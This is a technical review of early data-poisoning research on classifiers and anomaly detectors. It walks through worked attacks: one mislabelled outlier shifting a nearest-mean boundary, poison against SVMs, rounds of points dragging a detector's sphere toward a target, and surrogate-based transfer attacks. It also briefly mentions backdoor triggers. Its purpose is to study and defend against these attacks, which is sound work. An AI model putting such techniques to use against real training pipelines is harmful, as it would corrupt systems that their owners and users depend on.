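# Early research on poisoning training data to make classifiers err: Barreno et al. (2006), Biggio et al. (2012) and Mei and Zhu (2015)

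## How a classifier learns from data, and how bad data can mislead it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds examples to the training data or alters existing ones, without changing the software. Training then runs as usual but produces a system that makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. For example, a spam filter might start blocking ordinary mail, or a network monitor might stop flagging one kind of break-in. Security researchers use the term "evasion" for a different attack, in which the training data are sound and the attacker disguises an input to get it past the trained system.

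Three papers laid the groundwork for the study of poisoning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted the possible attacks on learning systems into types and worked out how much effort one of them would take against a simple anomaly detector, a program that flags whatever looks unlike its past data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to compute a damaging training example for the support vector machine, a very popular kind of classifier. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, then gave poisoning a general mathematical form, in which the attacker's optimisation problem of choosing the data contains the learner's problem of fitting a model to them.

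### Training, validation and testing

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It receives each input as a list of numbers called features, such as how often the word "credit" occurs in an email or how bright each pixel of an image is. It then returns one of two labels, by convention −1 or +1. A training algorithm chooses the rule for assigning labels by taking a set of examples with known labels and finding the rule that fits them best within some family of possible rules.

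"Best" needs a measure. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the rule's output f(x) is for an example whose true label is y; squared error, (f(x) − y)², is a common choice. Training usually minimises the total loss plus one more term:

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ J(f)

Here J(f) is a penalty on complicated rules, such as the sum of the squares of the rule's parameters, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Statisticians call this regularisation. It is needed because a flexible enough rule can fit its training examples perfectly and be useless on anything else. Barreno and colleagues give the extreme case of a lookup table that stores the label of every training example but cannot classify a new one.

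So a low loss on the training data proves little by itself, and careful researchers keep three sets of examples separate. They use the training set to fit the rule and a validation set, which the training algorithm never uses, to help make choices such as the value of λ. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the test error, which is the share of fresh examples that the classifier gets wrong. In their experiments on telling pairs of handwritten digits apart, Biggio and colleagues trained on 100 images, validated on 500 and tested on about 2,000 images of each digit. Unusually, the validation set belonged to the attacker, who used it to estimate the damage and adjust the poison.

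The procedure assumes that training examples and later inputs come from the same distribution, a condition Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. If it holds, a fairly simple rule that does well on a reasonably large training set will probably do well on later inputs. It often fails without any attack, because people's writing habits and network traffic change over time. A poisoner makes it fail on purpose, and nothing in the formula above would reveal that. As Mei and Zhu note, the learner carries out the same minimisation on the altered data without detecting the change. A validation set may not expose the problem either if the operator drew it from the same contaminated source.

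### One bad point

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough to work out by hand, such as the nearest-mean classifier. It averages the training points of each class and gives a new input the label of the closer average. The class means and variance used below come from an artificial data set in Biggio et al. (2012), reduced to one dimension.

Suppose each class supplies ten training points on a line, with the negative points averaging −1.5 and the positive points +1.5. The boundary then lies halfway between, at 0. Suppose also that future inputs follow bell curves around the same two means, each with variance 0.6, and that both classes are equally common. A negative input is misclassified if it lands more than 1.5, or 1.94 standard deviations, above its mean, which happens to about 2.6% of negative inputs. By symmetry, the positive class has the same error rate, so the overall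 test error is about 2.6%.

Now the attacker adds a single point at 9.5 and labels it negative. The ten negative points summed to −15; the eleven sum to −5.5, and their mean is −0.5. The boundary moves to the midpoint of −0.5 and 1.5, which is 0.5. Negative inputs fare slightly better than before, since only 0.5% of them now cross the line. But 9.8% of positive inputs fall below it, and the test error comes to 5.2%, about twice what it was. Other positions for the added point give other results:

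| Added "negative" point | Negative mean | Boundary | Positive inputs misclassified | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | 0 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| at 1.5 | −1.23 | 0.14 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| at 9.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| at 20.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25.9% | 13.0% |

The false label alone does little harm. Marking a typical positive point, at 1.5, as negative is the sort of mistake a tired human labeller makes, and it lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Most of the harm comes from where the attacker puts the point. If the point lies beyond 31.5, the mean of the negative class exceeds that of the positive class, and the classifier labels nearly every negative input positive.

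More clean data would help, but only partly. With a hundred points in each class, the poison at 9.5 would raise the error only from 2.64% to 2.67%. But an attacker free to choose any value could put the point at 99.5 instead, which would move the mean to −0.5, as before. Averaging is the weakness, because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so the farther away a point is, the more it shifts the mean, without limit.

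However, the point at 9.5 sits 14 standard deviations from the class it supposedly belongs to, so anyone who plotted the data would notice it. An attacker who has to stay inconspicuous must accept a smaller effect from each point or add more points, and much of the later research on attacks and defences is about this tradeoff.

### The support vector machine

Not every classifier depends on all its training points in this way. The support vector machine (SVM), which *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended to overlapping classes, depends only on points near the boundary between classes or on the wrong side of it. Biggio et al. (2012) attacked SVMs, and Mei and Zhu (2015) attacked them along with other learners.

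A linear SVM computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and labels the input by the sign of the score. The boundary, where the score equals zero, is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. If some hyperplane separates the two classes, many others usually do too. The SVM chooses the one with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin. The margin's edges are where the score equals −1 and +1, and its width is 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights mean a wider margin.

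Real classes overlap, and then no empty strip exists. The "soft margin" version lets points stray over the edge at a price:

minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss, which is zero for a point on the correct side of the margin and increases linearly with distance on the wrong side. If f(x) = x on the number line, a negative point at −1.5 has a loss of zero, one at −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and the poison point at 9.5 would have a loss of 10.5. The constant C sets the weight of these violations against the width of the margin. Hastie (2004) notes in lecture slides that the formula has the same loss-plus-penalty form as before, with λ equal to 1/C, so a small C means strong regularisation.

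The support vectors are the training points on the edge of the margin, inside it, or beyond it on the wrong side. The solution for w is a weighted sum of these points alone, with no weight larger than C. Deleting any other training point does not move the boundary. Lowering C reduces the penalty for margin violations, which allows a wider margin with more support vectors. In *Lab 09 SVM*, a small exercise from a statistics course, lowering C from 10 to 0.1 raised the number of support vectors from seven to sixteen.

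A poison point that lies beyond the margin on its own side has no effect on the SVM, however far out it is, and in that respect the SVM is more robust than a classifier built on means. But a point whose label contradicts those around it almost always becomes a support vector. C limits the weight on such a point but not its position, so a distant mislabelled point can still shift a linear SVM's boundary considerably.

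A straight line can't separate some classes, such as one that fills a disc and another that surrounds it. A line would work if the features were the squares and products of the original coordinates, because a circle's equation is linear in those. But computing all such products soon becomes impractical. Cortes and Vapnik remark that a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 on 200 features may require a hyperplane in a billion dimensions. An SVM needs only the dot products between pairs of points in the new features, and a function called a kernel can compute these directly from the original inputs. For two features, squaring the ordinary dot product, (u·v)², gives the same number as expanding each point into (u₁², √2u₁u₂, u₂²) and then taking the dot product. Another common kernel, the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is a similarity score that decreases with distance and produces curved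 boundaries of almost any shape.

Cortes and Vapnik also gave a bound for training data that can be separated without error: the expected error on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. Guarantees of this kind assume that the training data and new examples come from the same distribution, and poisoning the training data violates that assumption.

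### Spam filters, intrusion detectors and the work before 2006

Concern about hostile training data came out of computer security. Experts used to write the rules for intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for break-ins, but those rules often missed new kinds of attack. Learning from examples of normal and malicious traffic was a promising way to catch them. Spam filters also began to learn from examples. Spammers misspelled telltale words and padded their messages with innocent ones, and according to *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field by Biggio and Roli, they began hiding the text inside images around 2005. Filters soon became outdated, so operators retrained them on fresh data, much of which came from outsiders, since anyone can send an email. Biggio and colleagues mention honeypots, decoy machines that collect malware samples for training. An attacker with no access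 to the training database could still plant samples for a honeypot to collect. Attackers can also tamper gradually with a system that retrains continually, and Barreno and colleagues warned that this may be hard to detect.

In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied learning when an adversary picks some of the training examples. They proved that a learner can in general keep its error below ε only if the adversary controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target of 5% error, that is about 4.8% of the data. Security research in 2004 and 2005 mostly studied evasion. Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer, while Lowd and Meek worked out how to reverse-engineer a linear filter and find the words that would get a message past it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, dates the first practical poisoning attacks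 to 2006. Three groups published that year, including Barreno's. Another, led by James Newsome, misled a program that generates signatures for recognising malware.

Evasion became far better known after 2014 under the name "adversarial examples", when researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. Like poisoning, it ends in a wrong label. Biggio (2025), a keynote talk in *Wild Patterns*, shows how evasion works with a toy spam filter. The filter adds up a weight for each word it recognises and labels the message spam if the total is positive. A stock-market message scores +2 for "start" and +1 each for "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", a total of 6. The spammer rewrites two words as "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, and adds "campus", which has a weight of −4. The total drops to −1 and the message gets through. The filter's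 weights have not changed, so the next spammer has to disguise their message too. A poisoner would leave the message as it was and change the weights, for instance by getting the filter to train on emails marked legitimate that are full of "start" and "bang". After retraining, the original message might get through, and so might other people's spam that uses the same words.

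## What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that poisoning can ruin a classifier means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. A spammer may want one message delivered, while a vandal may want the filter switched off. Attackers' access also matters, since adding one email to a training set takes far less access than rewriting the whole set. Later threat models for machine learning build on categories that Barreno's group at Berkeley proposed. In his 2025 keynote, Biggio credited the group's work from 2006 to 2010 with the first consolidated view of the field.

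### Three axes

Barreno and colleagues' running example was a network intrusion detector. They used "intrusion" to mean a break-in to the computers the detector protects, and "attack" to mean an attempt to subvert the detector itself. They sorted attacks along three axes: influence, specificity and security violation.

Influence concerns whether the attacker can affect training. A causative attack, now usually called poisoning, manipulates the training data. An exploratory attack does not affect training and looks for weaknesses in the finished system, for instance by probing it. Evasion is a type of exploratory attack.

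Specificity is how particular the attacker is about which inputs to affect. Barreno and colleagues treated it as a spectrum, from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, where any input from a very general class will do.

The security violation is the harm done. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable.

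Two options on each axis make eight classes, four of them causative. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a longer journal version of the taxonomy, gives examples for all of them. In its example of a targeted integrity attack, a spammer plans to advertise with the words "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so a filter that records only which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the filter trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it will tend to let the advertisement through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and it is harder if the advertisement needs a word such as "Viagra" that the filter already treats as a strong sign of spam.

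The 2006 attack by James Newsome's group on the signature generator Polygraph can serve as an indiscriminate integrity attack. The attacker plants the same irrelevant features in every malicious sample that Polygraph trains on. Polygraph then treats those features as necessary to the malicious behaviour, so any later malicious sample without them gets through.

Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok's "allergy attack" is an availability attack on Autograph, which generates signatures for network worms. Autograph looks for machines that behave as if infected and derives blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker's machine scans the network until Autograph classifies it as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for a particular resource, so that Autograph learns to block those requests. The attack is targeted because it is aimed at one service. The dictionary attack on the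 SpamBayes spam filter is an indiscriminate version. It sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks normal mail.

The Berkeley group found almost no exploratory attacks on the availability of a learning system in the literature they surveyed. They suspected that an attacker who wants to cause a denial of service but can't influence training has easier ways to do it.

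### The 2010 revision

The 2010 paper kept the axes but redefined an availability attack as denial of service, usually through false positives, with the learner itself blocking legitimate users. This changed how some borderline attacks are classified. If poisoning makes a filter pass so much spam that its owner gives up on it, that is an availability attack by the 2006 definition, because the filter has become useless. It looks more like an integrity attack by the 2010 definition, because the errors are false negatives. Making a filter reject one particular message counted as a targeted availability attack in 2010, whereas in 2006 the attacker had to make the system unusable for a person or a service.

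Barreno and colleagues also gave the axes a job in a formal game between defender and attacker. In the causative version, play goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for shaping the training data and another for shaping the data that the finished system will face.
3. The training set X comes from the distribution that the attacker has influenced, and the learner fits a classifier f = H(X).
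4. Fresh examples arrive, again under the attacker's influence, and the players add up the cost Σ C(x, f(x), y), where y is the true label of x.

In the exploratory version, the attacker cannot influence X and can only respond to the finished classifier. The influence axis therefore determines the structure of the game and the order of moves, while the other two axes determine the defender's cost function C. C is high mainly for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. In a targeted attack, it is high for only a few inputs. If a merchant wants a filter to block a rival's newsletter, C is high when the filter marks that newsletter as spam and close to zero for everything else.

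Two assumptions in this game come up again in the debate over realism. The defender commits to the learning procedure H before the attacker moves, so the attacker can plan around it. Barreno and colleagues also assumed, to keep the exposition simple, that whatever harms the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit, though they said their arguments extend to other cost functions.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

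The three axes leave out how much the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the training set and one who could only guess at its contents would fall in the same cell of the taxonomy if both attempted the same targeted integrity attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) proposed a fuller description, covering the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which had appeared in a journal in 2014.

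The attacker's goal combines the security violation with the specificity of the attack, and adds privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier. The goal is expressed as a function that the attacker maximises, which makes it possible to speak of an optimal attack. Pavel Laskov and Marius Kloft had suggested expressing the goal this way, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014).

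The attacker's knowledge has five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and kind of decision function, the parameters of the trained classifier, and any feedback the attacker can get from it, such as the labels it returns for chosen inputs. Which part matters depends on the attack. In one of the paper's examples, a spammer wants to evade a linear filter and knows its features and weights. This spammer would gain nothing from also knowing the training data. A poisoner, however, has to predict how retraining will change the weights, which depends on the rest of the training set.

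Capability covers whether the attacker can influence training or only later inputs, whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes, how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can alter and by how much. Changes to features are limited in practice. Malware, for example, has to keep working after the attacker modifies it, and some features can't change independently of others.

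Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned these assumptions into a model of the data. If the attacker controls a share πᵧ of the samples in class y, the samples in that class follow a mixture:

p(x | y) = (1 − πᵧ) p_clean(x | y) + πᵧ p_attack(x | y)

The clean part keeps the distribution it would have had without an attack. A designer can therefore simulate poisoning by drawing a training set from the mixture, training on it and measuring the error, then repeating this for larger values of πᵧ. The simulation needs adjusting for attacks in which the attacker computes each new point from the current training set, because those points are not independent draws.

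### Terms in use today

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps the same outline. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attack can still violate availability, integrity or privacy. "Poisoning" has replaced "causative", and it now covers tampering with the model's parameters or the training code as well as the data.

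The meanings of integrity and availability have shifted again, though. NIST describes availability poisoning as indiscriminate degradation of a model on all samples, which is closer to the 2006 definition than to the 2010 one. Under NIST's definitions, changing the prediction on a few chosen samples is an integrity violation, whichever way the error goes. A merchant who gets a rival's newsletter blocked has therefore carried out a targeted availability attack in the 2010 terms, but a targeted poisoning attack, and so an integrity violation, in NIST's terms. The Berkeley group treated specificity and violation as separate axes, but in current usage they largely go together.

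Cinà and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a particular wrong label from those who want any wrong label, a distinction that the early work on two-class problems did not need. They also add the test data to the list of things an attacker may know, since an attack designed around specific test inputs does not generally work on others. In backdoor poisoning, a newer category, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and later puts the trigger on the inputs that they want misclassified.

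NIST uses three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was trained, but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the features and have similar data. Usage varies. Cinà and colleagues call attacks built on similar data "black-box transfer attacks", though they acknowledge that the attacker has partial knowledge.

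### Three different attackers

Under these headings, the attackers in the three founding papers have little in common except that they are all well informed. For Barreno et al. (2006), the table describes the attack they analysed mathematically, not their whole taxonomy.

| | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and colleagues | Mei and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get one chosen anomalous point accepted as normal | Raise the SVM's error on fresh data | Move the SVM or logistic regression to chosen weights, or change the sign of a regression slope |
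| Knowledge of the learner | Algorithm, features and current state | Learning algorithm | Learning algorithm and its settings |
| Knowledge of the data | Complete; in the basic model, every point is the attacker's | Training set, plus fresh samples from the same distribution | The whole original training set |
| What may be changed | Points added | Points added, with a label fixed in advance and features free | Features of existing examples, or the responses in linear regression |
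| Limit on the change | The detector trains only on points it already classifies as normal | Number of points, and bounds on their size where needed | A penalty on the total size of the change, or the smallest change that achieves the goal |
| Measure of success | Distance moved towards the goal for a given number of points | Hinge loss on a validation set; test error reported | Distance from the chosen weights, or the required sign, weighed against the size of the change |

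Only Biggio and colleagues aim directly to maximise error. They use the hinge loss on the attacker's validation set as a proxy, because classification error changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. On artificial data, they mapped both quantities for every position of the attack point in a square region and found that the hinge loss approximated the error well. NIST lists their attack under availability, which fits this aim.

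Barreno and colleagues analysed what is, in their terms, a causative targeted integrity attack. The detector draws a sphere around normal data, and the attacker moves the sphere so that the detector accepts one point that was outside it. The calculation leaves out errors on other traffic, though they could be severe. If the sphere's centre moves by more than two radii, the sphere no longer overlaps its original position, and the detector will flag everything it used to accept. The attack would then also ruin availability.

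In Mei and Zhu's examples, the attacker steers the model. For the SVM and logistic regression, the attacker's objective penalises the squared distance between the learned weights and a target weight vector w*. In their spam example, w* gives no weight to the word "credit" and otherwise resembles the original weights. Such a filter might classify nearly as well as before, so checking its test error might not arouse suspicion. The 2010 game assumed for simplicity that the attacker's gain matches the defender's loss, but that need not hold here. The general formula lets the attacker choose any suitable measure of how undesirable the learned model is, including one that rewards errors. But the reported experiments do not show how much a poisoner of this kind can raise the error rate.

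The attackers differ in access as much as in purpose. Mei and Zhu's attacker edits points already in the training set and, in the paper's demonstrations on classifiers, may change every feature of every point. That requires something like write access to the training database, whereas Biggio and colleagues' attacker only adds points.

An attacker who can choose the label of an added point also has considerable power. Biggio and colleagues called their method's reliance on this power an important practical limitation. If users label their own mail, a spammer can send any message but can't be sure it will receive the label the attack needs. NIST now treats lack of control over labels as a separate restriction, and attacks under it are called "clean-label". Cinà and colleagues reserve the term for slight, imperceptible changes that preserve the example's meaning. Mei and Zhu's classification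 attacks keep the original labels and penalise how much the examples change, but they don't require that a person would still give an altered example the same label.

All three papers also represent each example as a list of features. An attack computed for images of digits translates directly into an image, because each feature is a pixel. For email, someone would have to write a message that produces the required feature values, and Biggio and colleagues left that problem open.

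### Why assume a fully informed attacker?

Mei and Zhu called the attacker's full knowledge of the learning algorithm "a strong assumption" but defended it as a starting point. Biggio and colleagues wrote that it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the training data. They and others assumed it anyway, for two main reasons.

One reason to assume that the attacker knows everything is to find out how bad things could get. If a classifier withstands such an attacker, it should withstand one who knows less and has the same powers over the data. The converse does not hold, because many defences look good only against an attacker who is unaware of them. NIST therefore recommends white-box attacks for evaluating mitigations. But an attack with full knowledge is a worst case only if it makes the best possible use of that knowledge. The gradient method of Biggio and colleagues finds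 good local maxima, but is not guaranteed to find the highest. The damage they measured therefore shows what an informed attacker can do, but a cleverer one with the same information might do more.

The other reason is that defenders can't rely on secrecy. Barreno and colleagues assumed, as is standard in security, that everyone knows the learning algorithm, but they were less sure what else an attacker would know. They thought that hiding the features might be realistic for a system with few deployments, but anyone who obtains a copy of a widely distributed detector can test their own intrusions on it. The defender also can't count on keeping all the training data secret from someone who knows the application. The 2010 paper pointed out that an attacker might even record the network traffic while a detector gathers its training data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli made the same case for "security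 by design", in which designers look for weaknesses before deployment and don't rely on the attacker's ignorance of important details.

Secrecy makes the attacker's task harder. Barreno and colleagues observed that an attacker who does not know what type of boundary a detector uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm may need only a few. They also suggested that placing the boundary randomly would make targeted poisoning take more work if the attacker had imperfect feedback, and they listed the value of secrecy as an open question.

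Recent theory gives a partial answer for the random part. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the whole training set and the one test example that matters, and may then change a share η of the training examples. It does not assume that any available rule classifies the data perfectly. Earlier work had proved that in this setting the attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 1, even with a small η. A learner that chooses its rule partly at random can do much better. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that in this model the defender doesn't have to hide the random numbers, even though an attacker who sees them in advance faces what is in effect a deterministic learner. For any randomised learner with a given guarantee against attackers who cannot see its random numbers, there is another with the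 same guarantee against attackers who can. This works because the underlying distribution of the data is fixed independently of the random numbers.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge can also lead to a less accurate classifier. Barreno and colleagues preferred to overestimate the attacker, but they noted that making an algorithm more robust against worst-case attacks generally makes it less effective on average. An operator might lose accuracy every day by protecting a filter against someone who has read its entire training database, when no such attacker exists. So it matters how much damage an attacker can still do without full knowledge.

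### Attacks built on substitute data

In response to the objection that their attack was unrealistic, Biggio and colleagues said that an attacker could gather data of the same kind as the victim's and train a substitute model, called a surrogate, on it. The attacker then computes poison that damages the surrogate and plants it in the victim's training data. If the poison also damages the victim's model, the attack has transferred.

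This should work almost perfectly against a very simple learner, such as the nearest-mean classifier in the earlier example, with ten points per class and one added "negative" point at 9.5. An attacker who expects the clean negative points to average −1.5 will predict that the boundary moves by 0.5. If the victim's points average −1.75, a typical deviation for a sample of ten, the boundary moves by 0.51. In either case, the best place for the poison is as far to the right as the attacker dares. A classifier with a flexible, curved boundary is harder to predict, because the best position may depend on which training points lie nearby.

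*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) presented the first comprehensive evaluation of how poisoning attacks on availability transfer between models. The attacker in this study knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier, and cannot query the victim's model. The study covered evasion as well as poisoning, using data on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. The classifiers included logistic regression, ridge regression, linear and RBF SVMs, random forests and neural networks.

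Demontis and colleagues identified three things that decide how well an attack transfers, and a little calculus explains two of them. Let A(x) be the damage to the victim, such as its loss on validation data, after it has trained on a poison point at x. If the attacker moves the point by a small step δ, the damage changes by about δ · ∇A(x). With full knowledge, the best step of length ε follows the gradient and adds ε‖∇A(x)‖. An attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient instead. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the gain is

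ε ‖∇A(x)‖ cos θ

The factor ‖∇A(x)‖ measures how sensitive the victim is to poison, which varies between models and doesn't depend on who computes the poison. Stronger regularisation can make this factor smaller, and so may protect against poisoning as well as evasion. The factor cos θ measures how well the surrogate stands in for the victim. At an angle of 30 degrees the attacker keeps 87% of the gain, at 60 degrees half, and at 90 degrees none. The formula assumes small steps, but a poison point may move far from where it starts, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the formula. They confirmed that poisoning does more damage to victims with larger gradients and that better-aligned surrogates produce more effective attacks.

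The third influence is how much the attacker's objective varies from one training sample to another. A complex surrogate can have an irregular objective with many small peaks, some of which exist only because of its particular training sample. An attack that settles on one of these peaks may fail even against the same type of classifier trained on different data. Simpler surrogates have smoother, more stable objectives, and Demontis and colleagues found that they usually work better for the attacker, even when the victim's model is complex. The attacker therefore does not need to match the victim's model exactly, and sometimes should not. Decision trees and random forests have no gradients, so even an attacker who knows such a model completely may attack it through a differentiable surrogate.

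In a later survey, Cinà and colleagues write that transfer attacks succeed with high probability under mild conditions, and that most black-box poisoning relies on surrogates. NIST calls transfer the most popular way to produce availability poisoning in gray-box settings. Trial and error on the victim's own model is less attractive for poisoning than for evasion, because the attacker must wait for the victim to retrain to test a new poison point.

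This evidence answers much of the objection about the training data, because it shows that an attacker can do without the exact training set and the exact model. The attacker still needs to know which features the victim uses, and ideally needs substitute data from the same distribution as the victim's. This is fairly easy when the inputs are images and the features are pixels, but harder when the data is a company's internal network traffic, which an outsider may never have seen.

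## Dragging an anomaly detector towards a chosen point

A single distant point can ruin the nearest-mean classifier, but excluding abnormal-looking points from training could offer some protection. Barreno and colleagues calculated how much, using a detector simple enough for an exact answer.

The question came out of work on an email virus detector that a Berkeley team had built by 2005, which Nelson (2010) describes in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. The detector learned what users' outgoing mail normally looked like and flagged messages that departed from the pattern. The team had never considered that the training data might contain malicious examples. Nelson, one of Barreno's co-authors, went on to analyse what such examples could do to a simpler detector, a plain sphere, because the team's own was harder to handle mathematically. Nelson and Anthony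 Joseph published that analysis in 2006, and Barreno and colleagues presented its main results in their own paper the same year.

### The sphere and the best place to push it

The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the mean of its training data. It treats points inside the sphere as normal and points outside as anomalies. From time to time it retrains by adding the new points that the current sphere accepts, discarding the rest, and moving the centre to the mean of everything accepted so far. It never deletes old points, even if the sphere has since moved away from them.

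The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point G, such as a packet that breaks into a server. At the start, G lies outside the sphere. The attacker knows everything about the detector and, in the basic model, supplies every training point.

Suppose the centre c is currently the mean of M points, and the attacker adds a more points, all at a location p. The new centre is

c + (a / (M + a)) (p − c)

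Only movement towards G helps the attacker, so p should lie as far as possible in that direction. Because the detector discards any p more than R from the centre c, the best choice is the point where the line from c to G crosses the sphere. A point on the sphere at 60 degrees to that line would move the sphere only half as far towards G and would also push it sideways.

At the best location, p − c has length R, and the centre moves by R × a/(M + a), which is never more than one radius. The precaution therefore limits the damage that any single point can do. But the edge of the sphere moves with the centre, so after retraining the detector accepts points that it would have rejected before, and the attacker can place the next batch further out.

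### Counting the points

Let aᵢ be the number of points that the attacker places in round i, and Mᵢ the running total. Round i moves the centre by aᵢ/Mᵢ radii. Since aᵢ = Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁, this equals 1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ, and the displacement after T rounds, measured in radii, is

D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_(T−1)/M_T)

The first round has no ratio because the basic model gives the original centre no weight. The sphere moves a full radius in that round however many points the attacker uses, so one point is enough and M₁ = 1. After a displacement of D radii, the detector accepts a goal that was D radii beyond the original edge, which is D + 1 radii from the original centre.

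How should the attacker divide a budget of M points among T rounds? A large batch moves the sphere further today, but it also makes the sphere heavier, and every later batch then moves it less. The formula settles the matter. The attacker wants the sum of the ratios to be as small as possible, but their product is fixed, because M₁/M₂ × M₂/M₃ × … cancels down to 1/M. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. The running total should therefore grow by the same factor in every round, which gives

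D ≤ T − (T − 1) M^(−1/(T−1))

and, solving for M,

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

If the goal is three radii beyond the edge and the attacker has four rounds, the bound is (3/1)³ = 27 points. The attacker places 1, 2, 6 and 18 points, for running totals of 1, 3, 9 and 27, and the sphere moves by 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 3 radii. Three rounds would never be enough, because every round after the first moves the sphere by less than a radius.

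Spreading the attack over more rounds reduces the number of points needed. With ten rounds the bound falls to 9.6 points, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches e^(D−1), which is 7.4 here. Both figures are slightly too low because the calculation allows fractions of a point. An attacker with no time limit does best by placing one point per round, which moves the sphere by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … radii. The total is 2.93 radii after ten points and 3.02 after eleven, so the real minimum is eleven points.

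Nelson points out that this is the old puzzle of stacking blocks so that they extend over an edge. The stack can reach any distance, but each further unit takes far more blocks than the last. The same sum applies to the detector, so a displacement of 5 radii takes 83 points and one of 10 radii takes 12,367.

The basic model is too generous to the attacker, most of all for goals near the edge. With no clean data to hold the sphere in place, a single point is enough to reach any goal up to one radius outside. Barreno and colleagues therefore added N clean points at the start. The derivation is the same, except that the running total now begins at N and ends at N + M. The bound becomes

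M ≥ N [(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1] ≥ N (e^D − 1)

where the last expression is the limit for an attacker with unlimited rounds. The cost is now a multiple of the amount of clean data. For a goal three radii beyond the edge:

| Rounds | Bound with no clean data | Bound with 1,000 clean points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 34,400 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 20,000 |
| No limit | 7.4 | 19,100 |

The radius also matters because D is measured in radii. If the defender halves R, a goal that was 4 old radii from the centre is now 8 new radii away, so D rises from 3 to 7 and the attacker needs about 1.1 million points instead of about 19,100. Barreno and colleagues noted that a tightly fitted sphere is therefore more robust. But a tighter sphere also raises more false alarms, which limits how far the defender can shrink it.

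### How far to trust the result

An exponential bound on the attacker's effort seems to favour the defender, and Nelson called it a positive result. Under its assumptions, the bound also guarantees that no choice of points can do better, whereas testing a particular attack can't rule out a stronger one.

But the 2006 paper's analysis is narrow, and it reports no experiments on real or simulated traffic. It covers one goal point and one learner, which Barreno and colleagues called naive. Nelson had hoped to extend the analysis to the kind of SVM in the virus detector, but had not done so by 2010. In the model, the attacker also controls all the traffic once the attack begins, which Nelson later described as unrealistic. Barreno and colleagues suggested an extension that mixes in clean data at every round.

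The most serious problem with this protection is that it also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes. The sphere becomes hard to move because the detector never discards old points, so each new point, honest or malicious, carries less weight than the one before. If the network's normal traffic changes after a year, the detector will be very slow to follow, though following such changes was the reason for retraining it.

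### What forgetting costs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, studied the same sphere with a limited memory. The detector keeps a window of n points, and whenever it accepts a new one, it drops an old one. They found that the exponential protection disappears. The displacement after i attack points is

D = i/n

An attacker needs 3,000 points to move the sphere three radii if the detector keeps a window of 1,000 points, compared with about 19,100 if it starts with 1,000 clean points and discards nothing. With a window of n points, every new point has a weight of 1/n, so the sphere never becomes harder to move. Enlarging the window slows the attack in proportion, but it also slows the detector's adjustment to legitimate changes in the data.

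The formula is exact for a detector that subtracts one copy of the current average for each point it adds, and it holds in expectation for one that drops a random point. Dropping the oldest point is no safer, since the attacker knows in advance which point the detector will drop.

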